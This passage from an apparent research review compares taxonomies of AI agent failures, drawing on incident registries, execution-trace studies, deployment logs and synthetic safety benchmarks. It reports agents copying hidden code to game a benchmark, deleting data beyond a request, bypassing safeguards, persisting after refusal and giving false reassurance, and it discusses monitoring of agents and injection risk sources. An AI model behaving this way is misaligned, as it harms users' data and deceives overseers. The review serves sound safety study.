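*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the damage to the company that deployed the system. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AIID and other sources, and kept 68 for which a substantial part of the conversation was public. Their ten hazard categories include "brand damaging conduct", which a list centered on users would probably omit. Misinformation was the most common hazard, at more than a third of the incidents they reviewed, and damage to reputation made up 87% of the harms to companies. The 87% is unsurprising because, as they acknowledge, an incident had to become public before they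 could find it. They included only systems that exchange text with a person, so the PocketOS deletion would be hard to fit into their dataset, because the harmful step was a command to a hosting provider.

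## The Agent Incident Registry and the biases of public disclosure

Researchers can only sort incidents that somebody has made public, and people publish for different reasons. For example, a customer might complain after losing data, while a security researcher might report a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry*, by Divyanshu Kumar and four colleagues at the software company Anaconda, labels 487 records with how each became public. The records cover events disclosed from 2022 to September 5, 2026. The labels let researchers measure how much the route of disclosure affects the results.

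### Building the registry

The team searched 17 source channels, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, threat-intelligence reports, academic demonstrations, and press and court records. The search produced 602 candidates. The team linked candidates that had similar titles or shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or both vendor and date. A curator reviewed every link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

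The team admitted a record only if they could retrieve at least one supporting source and copy a sentence from it that established the event or vulnerability. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so the team left them out of the statistics. This rule filters out rumors, but a quotation only proves that a source made a claim, and the team did not reproduce the events.

Each event, attack campaign or vulnerability counts once, so a campaign with thousands of victims has the same weight as one deleted inbox. The registry omits deepfakes, disputes over training data, and chatbots that only produce forbidden text.

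One curator assigned or settled the original labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see those labels, so the team reasonably reports no kappa.

Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge that this is relevant to what they collected and how they coded it. On August 4, a month before the data cutoff, Anaconda (2026) announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI, the AI security company that publishes the registry. The team planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running by the cutoff. The data and code accompany the paper, so outsiders can check the labels, but it is harder for them to check for events the team never looked for.

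### Four routes to publication

The registry separates realized harm from demonstrated capability, and it records this outcome in a different field from the route.

| Route | What it covers | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An observed attack, misuse or attempt | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | A failure that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | A flaw in a released product that somebody reports | 199 | 2 (1%) |
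| Research demonstration | An attack or failure that researchers produce | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | | 487 | 184 (38%) |

This pattern partly follows from the definitions, since people who disclose a flaw responsibly hope to do so before anyone exploits it. One exception is a research demonstration in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented.

The overall 38% is an average of four very different rates, weighted by the number of records from each route. Changing only the mix of routes changes the average a lot. We calculated the alternatives below from the published counts.

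| Mix | Realized harm / records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 184 / 487 | 38% |
| Twice as many responsible disclosures | 186 / 686 | 27% |
| Twice as many safety failures | 271 / 579 | 47% |
| No responsible disclosures | 182 / 288 | 63% |

Agents are equally dangerous in every row. A company could move the figure toward 27% simply by paying researchers to find more flaws.

The mix also affects which categories look important. For most of their analysis, Kumar and colleagues use the 336 records in which a system based on generative AI took the action itself. Safety failures make up 38 of these records (11%), but 34 of the 81 with realized harm (42%). Someone who derived categories from all 336 records would conclude that agents' problems are mostly attacks, even though failures without an attacker are nearly as common as attacks in the wild among the 81. This difference within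 one dataset resembles the one between OWASP's lists and the complaints about coding agents.

### Ten websites supply half the records

Of those 336 records, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. The ten websites that supply the most records account for 170 records, but only 14 of the 81 with realized harm. Among the remaining records, the share with realized harm is 40%. The largest source, the independent research site embracethered.com, supplies 75 records, none with realized harm.

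Records from one website often share an author, a method and a set of interests, so they aren't independent evidence. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole websites instead of single records, which widened the range from 20–29% to 15–38%. Even the wider range describes only this collection, and neither 24% nor 40% is an estimate of how often agents cause harm.

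### Why autonomy appears to increase harm

The share of records with realized harm rises steeply with autonomy. The third column below shows how many records came from in-the-wild events or safety failures, the two routes where harm is common.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | In the wild or safety failure | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
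| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Researchers have published relatively few demonstrations against fully autonomous agents but many against assistants, which lowers the assistants' share of realized harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the full registry the same mix of routes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and did not rise steadily.

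This adjustment doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents do more damage, they will produce more safety failures, and holding the mix constant will hide part of that effect. A proper comparison would require knowing how many agents of each kind are in use, and for what tasks. The labels also reflect how independently an agent acted during the event, so an agent that ignored its approval step could count as more autonomous because it misbehaved.

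### The crosswalk to OWASP's ten categories

The registry assigns its records to OWASP's categories, ASI01 to ASI10, using a written rule for each. For example, ASI03 requires evidence of abused credentials, permissions or identity. ASI02 applies if the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but stayed within its permissions. The rules use the registry's structured fields where possible, and otherwise titles and notes. The team kept the curator's earlier codes, added any others that the rules supported, and recorded a reason for each exception.

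The team marked 36 records as outside the list's scope, mostly because they involve perception or planning failures in physical systems that don't use generative AI. The other 451 records each received at least one code, and 350 received more than one. They have 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 per record.

Full coverage is mostly a product of the rules, several of which are broader than the definitions in Sotiropoulos's slides. ASI09, for example, no longer requires an attacker, only someone who relies too much on wrong output and acts on it. ASI10 covers almost any harmful behavior outside an agent's intended function or authorized scope, and even agents operated by adversaries. The deleted folder, which was awkward to place under the slides' definitions, fits the registry's version of ASI02. The crosswalk therefore shows that ten widened categories can hold these records, which is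 much weaker support for OWASP's list than full coverage suggests.

The coding process was also unlikely to reveal a gap. For 175 of the 451 records, the codes came only from the rules, and nobody coded the records without seeing earlier labels. A better test would freeze the rules and apply them to records added after September 5, with "none of these" as an option.

Kumar and colleagues warn against using the ASI counts to measure how common each category is. However, the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), suggests that users could query the registry to settle whether goal hijacking "accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents". A query can only count disclosed incidents, and the result would depend on whether the user counted all of an incident's codes or only the primary one.

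### Failures that never reach a registry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

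Small differences at each filter multiply. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a quiet failure has a 60% chance. About 53% of the dramatic failures (0.9⁶) would reach the database, compared with 5% of the quiet ones (0.6⁶). Dramatic failures would look about eleven times as common even if both kinds happened equally often.

Some failures go unnoticed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, gives growing dependency as an example of a slow harm that is easily missed. Users may also see strange behavior without realizing it is significant, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected cases of apparent scheming by AI systems from posts on the social network X.

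Companies keep other failures to themselves. According to the same study, confidentiality can prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,901 public AI incidents against companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%), so investor filings are a poor source of new cases. Companies must disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which would almost never include a deleted folder. The comparison can't show how many incidents remain secret, because all 1,901 were already public.

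Other legal duties add little to the public record. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for those authorities to combine the reports or publish them. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and New York's will do the same from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

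Language and news coverage also affect which incidents are recorded. The registry's team searched in English and didn't record where events happened, so the resulting gap can't be measured from its data. The AIID depends heavily on a small group of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their methods submit articles they happen to read. Changes in news coverage can even reverse the apparent trend in incidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent.

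Vendors that publish more of their flaws will tend to look worse. A company that invites researchers to report flaws and publishes the results will accumulate records, while a competitor that discourages reports may have none. Enkrypt AI warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", and the Agent Incident Registry rejects vendor rankings for the same reason.

Controls that work rarely appear in public incident reports. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source doesn't establish whether a control worked, so Kumar and colleagues left this field out of their analysis. A control may have existed even where the source doesn't mention one. Even complete records would give a distorted picture of how well controls work. Suppose a confirmation step stops 95 of every 100 dangerous deletions and people publish only the five that get through. Every published case would then show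 the step failing, although it works 95% of the time.

### Aviation reports and data breaches

Aviation deals with some of these problems by making reporting safer. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything they believe compromised safety. People who report within 10 days receive limited immunity from enforcement, and NASA may not give the FAA information that could identify anyone involved. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, expert analysts code the reports, but NASA doesn't verify them.

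These protections address a real obstacle to reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews with pilots operating in Greece, which found that fear of blame, stigma and career damage discouraged them from reporting. A programmer whose agent has deleted a company's database probably has similar fears, but immunity from a regulator would do little for someone who holds no license and worries mostly about an employer. A reporting system for agent incidents would therefore need a different kind of protection.

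Even after nearly fifty years, the system can't measure how often problems occur. The people who could report vary in awareness and motivation, and immunity encourages reports from those who may have broken a rule. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards. That advice suits agent incidents well, since one credible report is enough to justify adding a category, but even a large number of voluntary reports may not show how common such incidents are.

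Data-breach researchers have done more to obtain cases that victims never publicize. Verizon's annual breach report uses VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing security incidents. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, from almost a hundred contributors. The contributors include forensic investigators, police forces and cyber insurers, who learn about breaches because victims need their help. Agent researchers could work with similar partners, such as insurers and hosting companies. Railway, for example, knew exactly how the PocketOS deletion happened and how much data it recovered.

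VERIS also covers accidents. Its seven types of action include error and environmental causes alongside hacking and malware, so a security vocabulary can describe incidents that have no attacker.

Verizon's *Appendices* (2024) are unusually explicit about missing data. Analysts treat "unknown" as unmeasured and exclude it from sample sizes, but they count "other" because the value was known and had no category. If an agent registry combined the two, readers could not distinguish gaps in its sources from gaps in its taxonomy.

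The public VERIS Community Database also has a published selection method. Its maintainers choose most cases at random but deliberately add healthcare breaches and some priority incidents. Verizon marks these additions and publishes the totals needed to correct for them. In 2016, 516 of 1,996 cases were healthcare additions. Without the correction, a reader might conclude that hospitals were unusually prone to breaches that year.

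Even so, the breach data is not representative. Verizon still describes a "culture of secrecy" around incidents and cautions that differences between industries partly reflect their reporting rules.

### What an incident report should contain

More reports would be of limited help if they left out the causes of incidents. The Agent Incident Registry lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown" in all 487 records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what reports should include and what information companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

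They start from three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as a vague request, excessive access or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that an agent has a humanlike mind.

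| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning, with timestamps |
| System | The exact model and system version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details and a log of changes; for severe incidents, access to the system itself |
| Tools | Each tool's version, what it allows and what access it requires | What the agent attempted, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

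In the deleted folder case, the activity log could show whether the agent misread the request or understood it and chose a bad command. The tool information could show that the folder was shared. The model's written reasoning should be read with caution because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

No existing arrangement provides all this information. Public databases allow comparisons across companies but lack logs, and the companies that hold the logs have poor incentives to share what they find. Governments could require disclosure and collect reports across companies, although Ezell and colleagues doubt that every regulator has the expertise to analyze them.

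Keeping complete logs is expensive and creates privacy risks, so companies often delete them quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for no retention. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period that companies would extend if an investigation became necessary, and longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious. But an extension works only if somebody notices the problem before the logs are deleted. The developer whose coding agent set up an oversized Azure database found out from a bill six months later, when logs kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

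## Failure categories coded and clustered from agents' execution traces

Researchers derive failure categories from agents' execution traces by reading and coding the traces by hand, or by having software group similar steps and then checking the groups. Both methods can find mistakes that nobody reported. But most of the traces available to outside researchers come from benchmarks, where agents work on test problems and no real users can be harmed.

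### MAST and hand coding

The best-known list built from traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to which Li and colleagues mapped their own failure types. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived it from five systems in which several agents share a task. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate software companies, were asked to write programs, HyperAgent to fix bugs in existing software, AG2 to solve math problems, and a team of agents on the AppWorld benchmark to operate services such as Gmail and Spotify. The researchers chose tasks each system was meant to handle and collected more than 30 traces per system.

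The annotators followed grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build an explanation from their data instead of testing one they already have. They labeled over 150 traces without preset categories (open coding), took notes, and compared each new label with the existing ones until further traces added nothing new (saturation). They then grouped the labels into failure modes. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on this stage.

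Three annotators tested the draft list by separately coding five traces, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.24. Over three rounds of coding, which covered 15 traces in all, they rewrote, merged, split and removed modes. The list went from 18 modes to 14, and kappa rose to 0.88. The percentages below come from the April 2025 version of the paper, which covers more than 200 traces.

| Group | Failure modes and their share of all labels | Total |
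|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Step repetition (17.1%), disobeying the task specification (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%), loss of conversation history (3.3%), disobeying the role specification (0.5%) | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Mismatch between reasoning and action (14.0%), failing to ask for clarification (11.6%), task derailment (7.2%), conversation reset (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) | 36.9% |
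| Task verification | Premature termination (7.8%), no or incomplete verification (6.8%), incorrect verification (6.7%) | 21.3% |

By our calculation, the exact percentages fit a total of 601 labels, only one of which is "ignoring another agent's input". A second diagram in the same paper, apparently left over from an earlier count, fits 191 labels, including nine for that mode. The total tripled while this mode fell from nine cases to one, so the team must have relabeled some traces or counted different ones. The share of verification failures also dropped, from 31% to 21%. These frequencies are much less stable than one would expect from a kappa of 0.88, and 15 traces were almost certainly too few to test the definitions of the rarest modes.

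Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label more traces than people could read. The model agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement. Most modes are absent from most traces, so random labeling in the same proportions would match the experts about 74% of the time. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems and two benchmarks that the team had not used to write the list, which is good evidence that the definitions transfer to similar systems. But a model that checks only for the 14 listed modes can't find new ones, and the team doesn't claim that the list is complete.

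*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that arise when agents work for different people and keep information private. These failures have no counterpart in MAST. Three of MAST's modes, including step repetition, the most common mode in the table, depend on the agents sharing one process and don't arise when each agent has its own context.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with MAST, replaces the fixed list with one that language models write for each system from its own traces. On a set of traces that experts had labeled, these categories matched the experts with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the handwritten categories that came with the traces.

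The lists for six domains had little in common. Their average Jaccard similarity (the number of categories two lists share divided by the number that appear in either) was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 categories would score with five in common. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues take this as evidence that no fixed checklist is enough. But the score is low partly because the method reserves one part of each list for failures specific to the agents' roles and another for failures specific to the domain. Running the method twice on the same traces would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Separate lists help a developer repair one system, but they are of little use for comparing harm across products.

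### How clustering produces categories

Clustering replaces most of the reading with software. The details vary, but a typical procedure has six steps.

1. Researchers split each trace into single actions, or keep whole runs together.
2. A language model summarizes each piece in a sentence or two. The summary leaves out details such as project names, because otherwise the software would group actions by project.
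3. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,500 or 3,000 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.
4. An algorithm groups nearby vectors. In k-means, the most common choice, the researcher picks the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centers, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until little changes.
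5. A language model names each group from a sample. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) gives the model ten summaries from inside the group and ten from outside, which should help it name what sets the group apart.
6. People check the result against the original traces.

The last step, expert review, can be thorough. In *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety, three experts separately judged each episode as safe or unsafe, using the instruction, the full trace, the state of the environment and the outcome. They then discussed their disagreements. But they reviewed only episodes selected through clustering, so they couldn't correct for anything left out at that stage.

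In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) used a variant of this procedure to look for misbehavior instead of failed tasks. They analyzed more than 63,000 actions by coding agents, plotting the vectors on a two-dimensional map instead of sorting them into fixed groups. They then highlighted the areas where one model, or one version of the tasks, was overrepresented. A person read examples from those areas and decided whether anything was wrong.

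This exposed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks agents to rewrite it. The projects still contained their version history, from which agents were copying the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A list of known failures could easily have missed the copying. When the researchers showed a language model the same trick on another benchmark, SWE-bench, the model described the action as "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report describing the problem.

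Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehavior, averaging each figure over ten runs.

| How the reviewer picks actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench (unsolvable tasks) | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With a standard clustering algorithm | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| At random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

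In the SWE-bench data, the copying made up only 2% of the model's actions. Without summaries, the method did no better than random picks on this data. Ordinary clustering did worse on average, although its results varied widely between runs.

The ranks somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they count only actions from the group known to contain the misbehavior. The method also depends on differences between groups. If every model were equally likely to delete files without asking, that behavior would not stand out on the map.

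### How the summary prompt and the number of groups change the categories

Suppose a researcher wants to cluster six invented actions by an office agent.

| | Request | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A | Free some disk space | Deleted a folder shared with colleagues |
| B | Delete last week's temporary files | Deleted them |
| C | Draft a reply to a client | Wrote the reply and sent it |
| D | Email the report to the team | Emailed it |
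| E | Compare prices for a monitor | Bought a monitor |
| F | Order printer paper | Ordered it |

The researcher could ask for summaries of what the agent did or of how that compared with the request. The table shows plausible results for each.

| Summary prompt | Two groups | More groups |
|---|---|---|
| "What did the agent do?" | Changing files (A, B); sending and ordering (C, D, E, F) | Deletions (A, B); emails (C, D); purchases (E, F) |
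| "How did the action compare with the request?" | As requested (B, D, F); beyond the request (A, C, E) | As requested (B, D, F); unrequested deletion (A); unrequested email (C); unrequested purchase (E) |

Under the first prompt, every group mixes a harmless action with an unwanted one, and adding groups doesn't separate them. The second prompt does, but only because the researcher already suspected that overstepping was the problem. With two groups, it produces a category much like Wang and colleagues' boundary violation, and with four, it produces categories closer to the concrete actions in BAD-ACTS.

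Published prompts influence the resulting categories in the same way. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* asks a language model to group summaries of unsafe behavior by the "linguistic or semantic patterns" that trigger it. The categories will therefore describe the wording of requests, which is a cause, even if the same summaries could equally be grouped by the damage done.

There is no generally correct number of groups. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, uses five, partly because this number separates short traces in which the agent finds the relevant code before editing from short traces in which it alternates between edits and tests. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* starts with too many groups by design. When looking for harm, too many groups is probably safer than too few, because a reviewer can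 easily merge two similar groups but may never notice a dangerous action in a large, otherwise harmless group.

### Why rare events form no cluster

K-means minimizes the total squared distance between the vectors and their centers, so in a large dataset a few unusual actions have little influence on where the centers go. Even when the algorithm isolates them, researchers may discard them. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) clusters the decisions of an access-control system and finds groups of 58 and 37 cases, plus three groups of one case each. It treats the single-case groups as negligible, although one unusual decision in such a system might let an intruder in.

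Hand coding has an advantage here because a reader can create a category for a single alarming case, but the reader still has to come across that case. If an agent destroys someone's data in one run out of 10,000, a sample of 200 traces has a 98% chance of containing no example.

Clusters can also hide new kinds of failure. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for analyzing agents' steps that can assign each new step to the nearest existing cluster. Every step then gets a category, however badly it fits, with no residual category to show that the list is outdated. Dar acknowledges that behavior drifts and that an old taxonomy can impose a "stale lens" on new data. The system also has an experimental sorting method with a "none of these" option, which would be better for testing whether a list is complete.

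### A failed task is not a harm

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which the system doesn't achieve the task's objective. The agents tested on AppWorld failed 87% of the time by that definition, but nobody loses money or data when an agent fails a benchmark task. None of the 14 failure modes in their taxonomy, MAST, is a type of damage.

An agent can also cause harm while succeeding at its task. In the deleted-folder example, the worker asked for disk space and got 40 gigabytes, so a test that checked only free space would record a success. The agents that copied code on Commit0 passed their tests by misbehaving. A researcher who collects only failed runs will miss both.

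Some newer work records how agents behave separately from whether they complete the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, counts unsafe behaviors separately from task scores, for two models on 108 tasks each. *MASIF* (2026) looks for hidden process failures in 1,828 multi-agent traces from both successful and failed runs. A language model labeled the traces, and two people audited 45 of them. They found 21 failures the model had missed, but only five of these turned up in both people's audits, so each person had also missed some despite reading the full traces closely.

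Traces show near misses well. Suppose the agent had tried to delete the shared folder and the operating system had blocked it. The worker would have had nothing to complain about, and the attempt probably wouldn't appear in the AIID or a bug tracker, but the trace would contain the command.

Execution traces usually don't show what happened after a failure. A trace of the PocketOS deletion would show the command that deleted the database, but probably not the outage or the recovery of the data. To turn a category of failures into a category of harms, someone has to find out what happened to the people affected.

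### What deployment logs add

Companies that run agents have traces of real work, including sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can calculate how often failures occur. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of sessions in which programmers at Meta had clicked "Dislike" on a coding agent, and defined a short list of misbehaviors. They then had a language model look for each one in about 42,900 randomly sampled sessions.

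| Misbehavior | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated tool failures | 14.0% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% |
| Infinite loops | 5.2% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

Al Hasan and Biswas couldn't estimate such rates from bug reports. The rates are approximate, since the team required only that at least 80% of the flags for each misbehavior be correct. They also count misbehavior regardless of damage, so an unrequested change could be a stray edit that the programmer reverses in seconds or a deleted database. The categories came from disliked sessions, so they lean toward problems that users notice.

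*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that dependence on users. Researchers from ByteDance and universities collected 252,557 sessions from two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, over six weeks and set aside 20,000 for finding categories. One language model extracted possible misbehavior with supporting evidence, another grouped equivalent findings, and people chose which groups to keep.

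The 28 resulting families the team evaluated include leaking secrets, weakening security, bypassing a safeguard, persisting after the user says no, and giving false reassurance about a risk. Many of the families would fit a list of agent harms, but others, such as malformed tool arguments, are ordinary malfunctions.

No family is devoted to destructive commands, although the paper mentions them as an example of bad behavior and they appear in about a quarter of the complaints that Al Hasan and Biswas studied. Min and colleagues may have counted some as "scope creep". Their selection rule may also have excluded such commands, because it kept only recurring behaviors that a program could locate from events in the trace. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear about twice in the 20,000 they searched for categories and about 25 times in the full collection.

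To test models, the team stopped each recorded session just before the misbehavior and asked nine models for the next step. The models responded acceptably 26.7% of the time on average, and 6.9% of the time when the risk was leaking a secret. The researchers chose moments at which an agent had misbehaved in the original session, so these figures don't mean that agents leak secrets in 93% of sessions.

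Another example is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic used its model Claude to rate 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, and grouped similar actions into clusters. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, including some as routine as emailing a customer.

One of the riskiest clusters consisted of code for stealing access keys, disguised as a normal software feature. Anthropic suspects that many such actions were safety tests, but it can't tell whether a given action was real or simulated. It analyzed each call in isolation, so it couldn't detect a series of harmless-looking calls that led to a bad outcome. It also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, a rule most likely to exclude rare, severe events. Privacy limits kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

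Logs can also show controls in use, which incident records seldom do. In Anthropic's coding product, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. When the agent itself stopped, it did so to get approval for an action 11% of the time. Some of those pauses probably prevented damage.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its staff's sessions with coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees had reported and others they hadn't. Outsiders can't check this claim without the logs, but it suggests that collections based on user reports may miss cases.

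A company could match its logs to support tickets, refunds and restored backups. That would link a command to the harm it caused someone, which these studies of agents' behavior do not do.

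## Taxonomies written by language models to test language-model agents

Companies rarely publish logs of their agents' work, so many researchers have language models invent test cases. A model can write the scenarios, simulate the tools, and judge what an agent did. In most of these systems, people still choose the categories of harm, and models write nearly everything below them. At least one system has a model choose the categories too, so its tests probably can't reveal a harm that the model failed to list.

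### From a category to a verdict

An early test, ToolEmu, used a language model to simulate the environment in which agents called their tools. Newer systems use models at almost every step. For example, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) defines 16 kinds of failure, such as drifting away from the original task. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 expanded these into 100 candidates per kind, an automated filter kept 60, and people checked a sample. The final set has 1,072 scenarios, of which people wrote 112.

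GPT-5.4 also builds the simulated tools, plays a user who pressures the agent, and serves as the main judge. In one scenario, an agent has to update a building permit. The summary lists every inspection as passed, but the source records list a fire-safety inspection as pending. The simulated user mentions the approaching deadline and asks the agent to rely on the summary. The agent checks the records, ignores the contradiction and closes the permit. The simulated environment flags a forbidden tool call, and the judge labels the whole episode unsafe.

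Across 12 models, the judges labeled 47.1% of episodes unsafe on average. Jia and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's verdicts against verdicts from three other models and from people. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also among the 12 models tested.

The table compares this system with two others, ATBench and VERA.

| Step | ForesightSafety-SAGE | ATBench | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Researchers | Researchers | A model, from about 800 papers |
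| Scenarios | Experts write seeds, a model expands them | A model | A model |
| Tools | A model simulates them | A model invents the output of real and simulated tools | Working services, such as an email server, in an isolated environment |
| Agent's actions | Real agents | A model writes them to a plan | Real agents |
| Verdict | Code flags forbidden tool calls, models judge the episode | The plan sets it, then models and people check it | Code that a model wrote |
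| Human checks | Samples | Every trace | None reported |

### AgentDoG's categories and ATBench's scripted traces

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released *AgentDoG* in January 2026. It is a taxonomy and a family of guard models that classify an agent's traces as safe or unsafe. ATBench is the accompanying benchmark. The taxonomy has three dimensions, and every unsafe trace gets one label from each.

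| Dimension | What it records | Categories | Closest label for the deleted folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where the danger entered | 8 | Inherent agent or model failure |
| Failure mode | What the agent did wrong | 14 | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Real-world harm | What damage followed | 10 | Functional and opportunity harm |

People wrote the categories in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They worked from the top down, breaking the causal chain of a failure into three questions instead of collecting a list of known risks. This avoids mixing levels, a problem in OWASP's Top 10. But a tidy structure doesn't guarantee that the categories match what happens to users. None of the ten harms is data loss, although it was common in the complaints about coding agents that Al Hasan and Biswas studied. The deleted folder therefore falls into a category that is partly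 a catch-all for poor performance the other nine don't cover.

The taxonomy determines what each synthetic trace contains. The pipeline picks one category from each dimension, decides whether the trace should end safely, and selects candidate tools. A planning model then writes a task and marks the step where the danger enters. Other model calls write the user's request, the tool calls, the tools' output and the agent's replies. If the chosen source is corrupted tool output, for example, the simulated tool returns the corrupted text at the marked step. The agent acts on that text in the unsafe version and notices the corruption in the safe version. Some longer traces introduce the danger early and trigger it several turns later.

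So the agent in an ATBench trace fails because the plan requires it to. Li, Luo and colleagues say the benchmark tests whether guard models can recognize unsafe traces and doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. Because the failures are planned, the traces are also a poor place to look for new kinds of failure.

Filtering generated traces can make gaps in a taxonomy harder to find. Automated checks kept about 52% of the traces generated for AgentDoG's training data, and one common reason for rejection was a mismatch between a trace and its assigned categories. Most of the mismatched traces were probably just badly written, but some may fit no category at all, and a researcher testing whether the list is complete would want to see those.

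The three dimensions allow 1,120 combinations (8 × 14 × 10). The current ATBench has 497 unsafe traces, so more than half of the combinations can't appear in it. Many of those would make little sense anyway, but a claim to cover every category is much weaker than a claim to cover every combination.

Five of the researchers reviewed all 1,000 traces in the current version. They changed only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts but corrected at least one category label in 129 of the unsafe traces, about a quarter. In a separate test, three annotators labeled 50 unsafe traces. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on both risk source and harm, and 67.3% on failure mode. The best guard model scored 16.5% on failure mode, where random guessing among 14 categories would score about 7%. Li, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that unclear boundaries between the categories explain part of this.

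### The categories added for OpenClaw and Codex

*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) extended the taxonomy to OpenClaw, whose agents work across a user's applications and message channels, and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Dimension | Added for OpenClaw | Added for Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Unclear identity of the sender or session; contaminated memory or session state; compromised skill or plugin; exploited flaw in the platform or a tool; misread priority among policies | Instructions planted in repository files; compromised software dependency or Model Context Protocol server |
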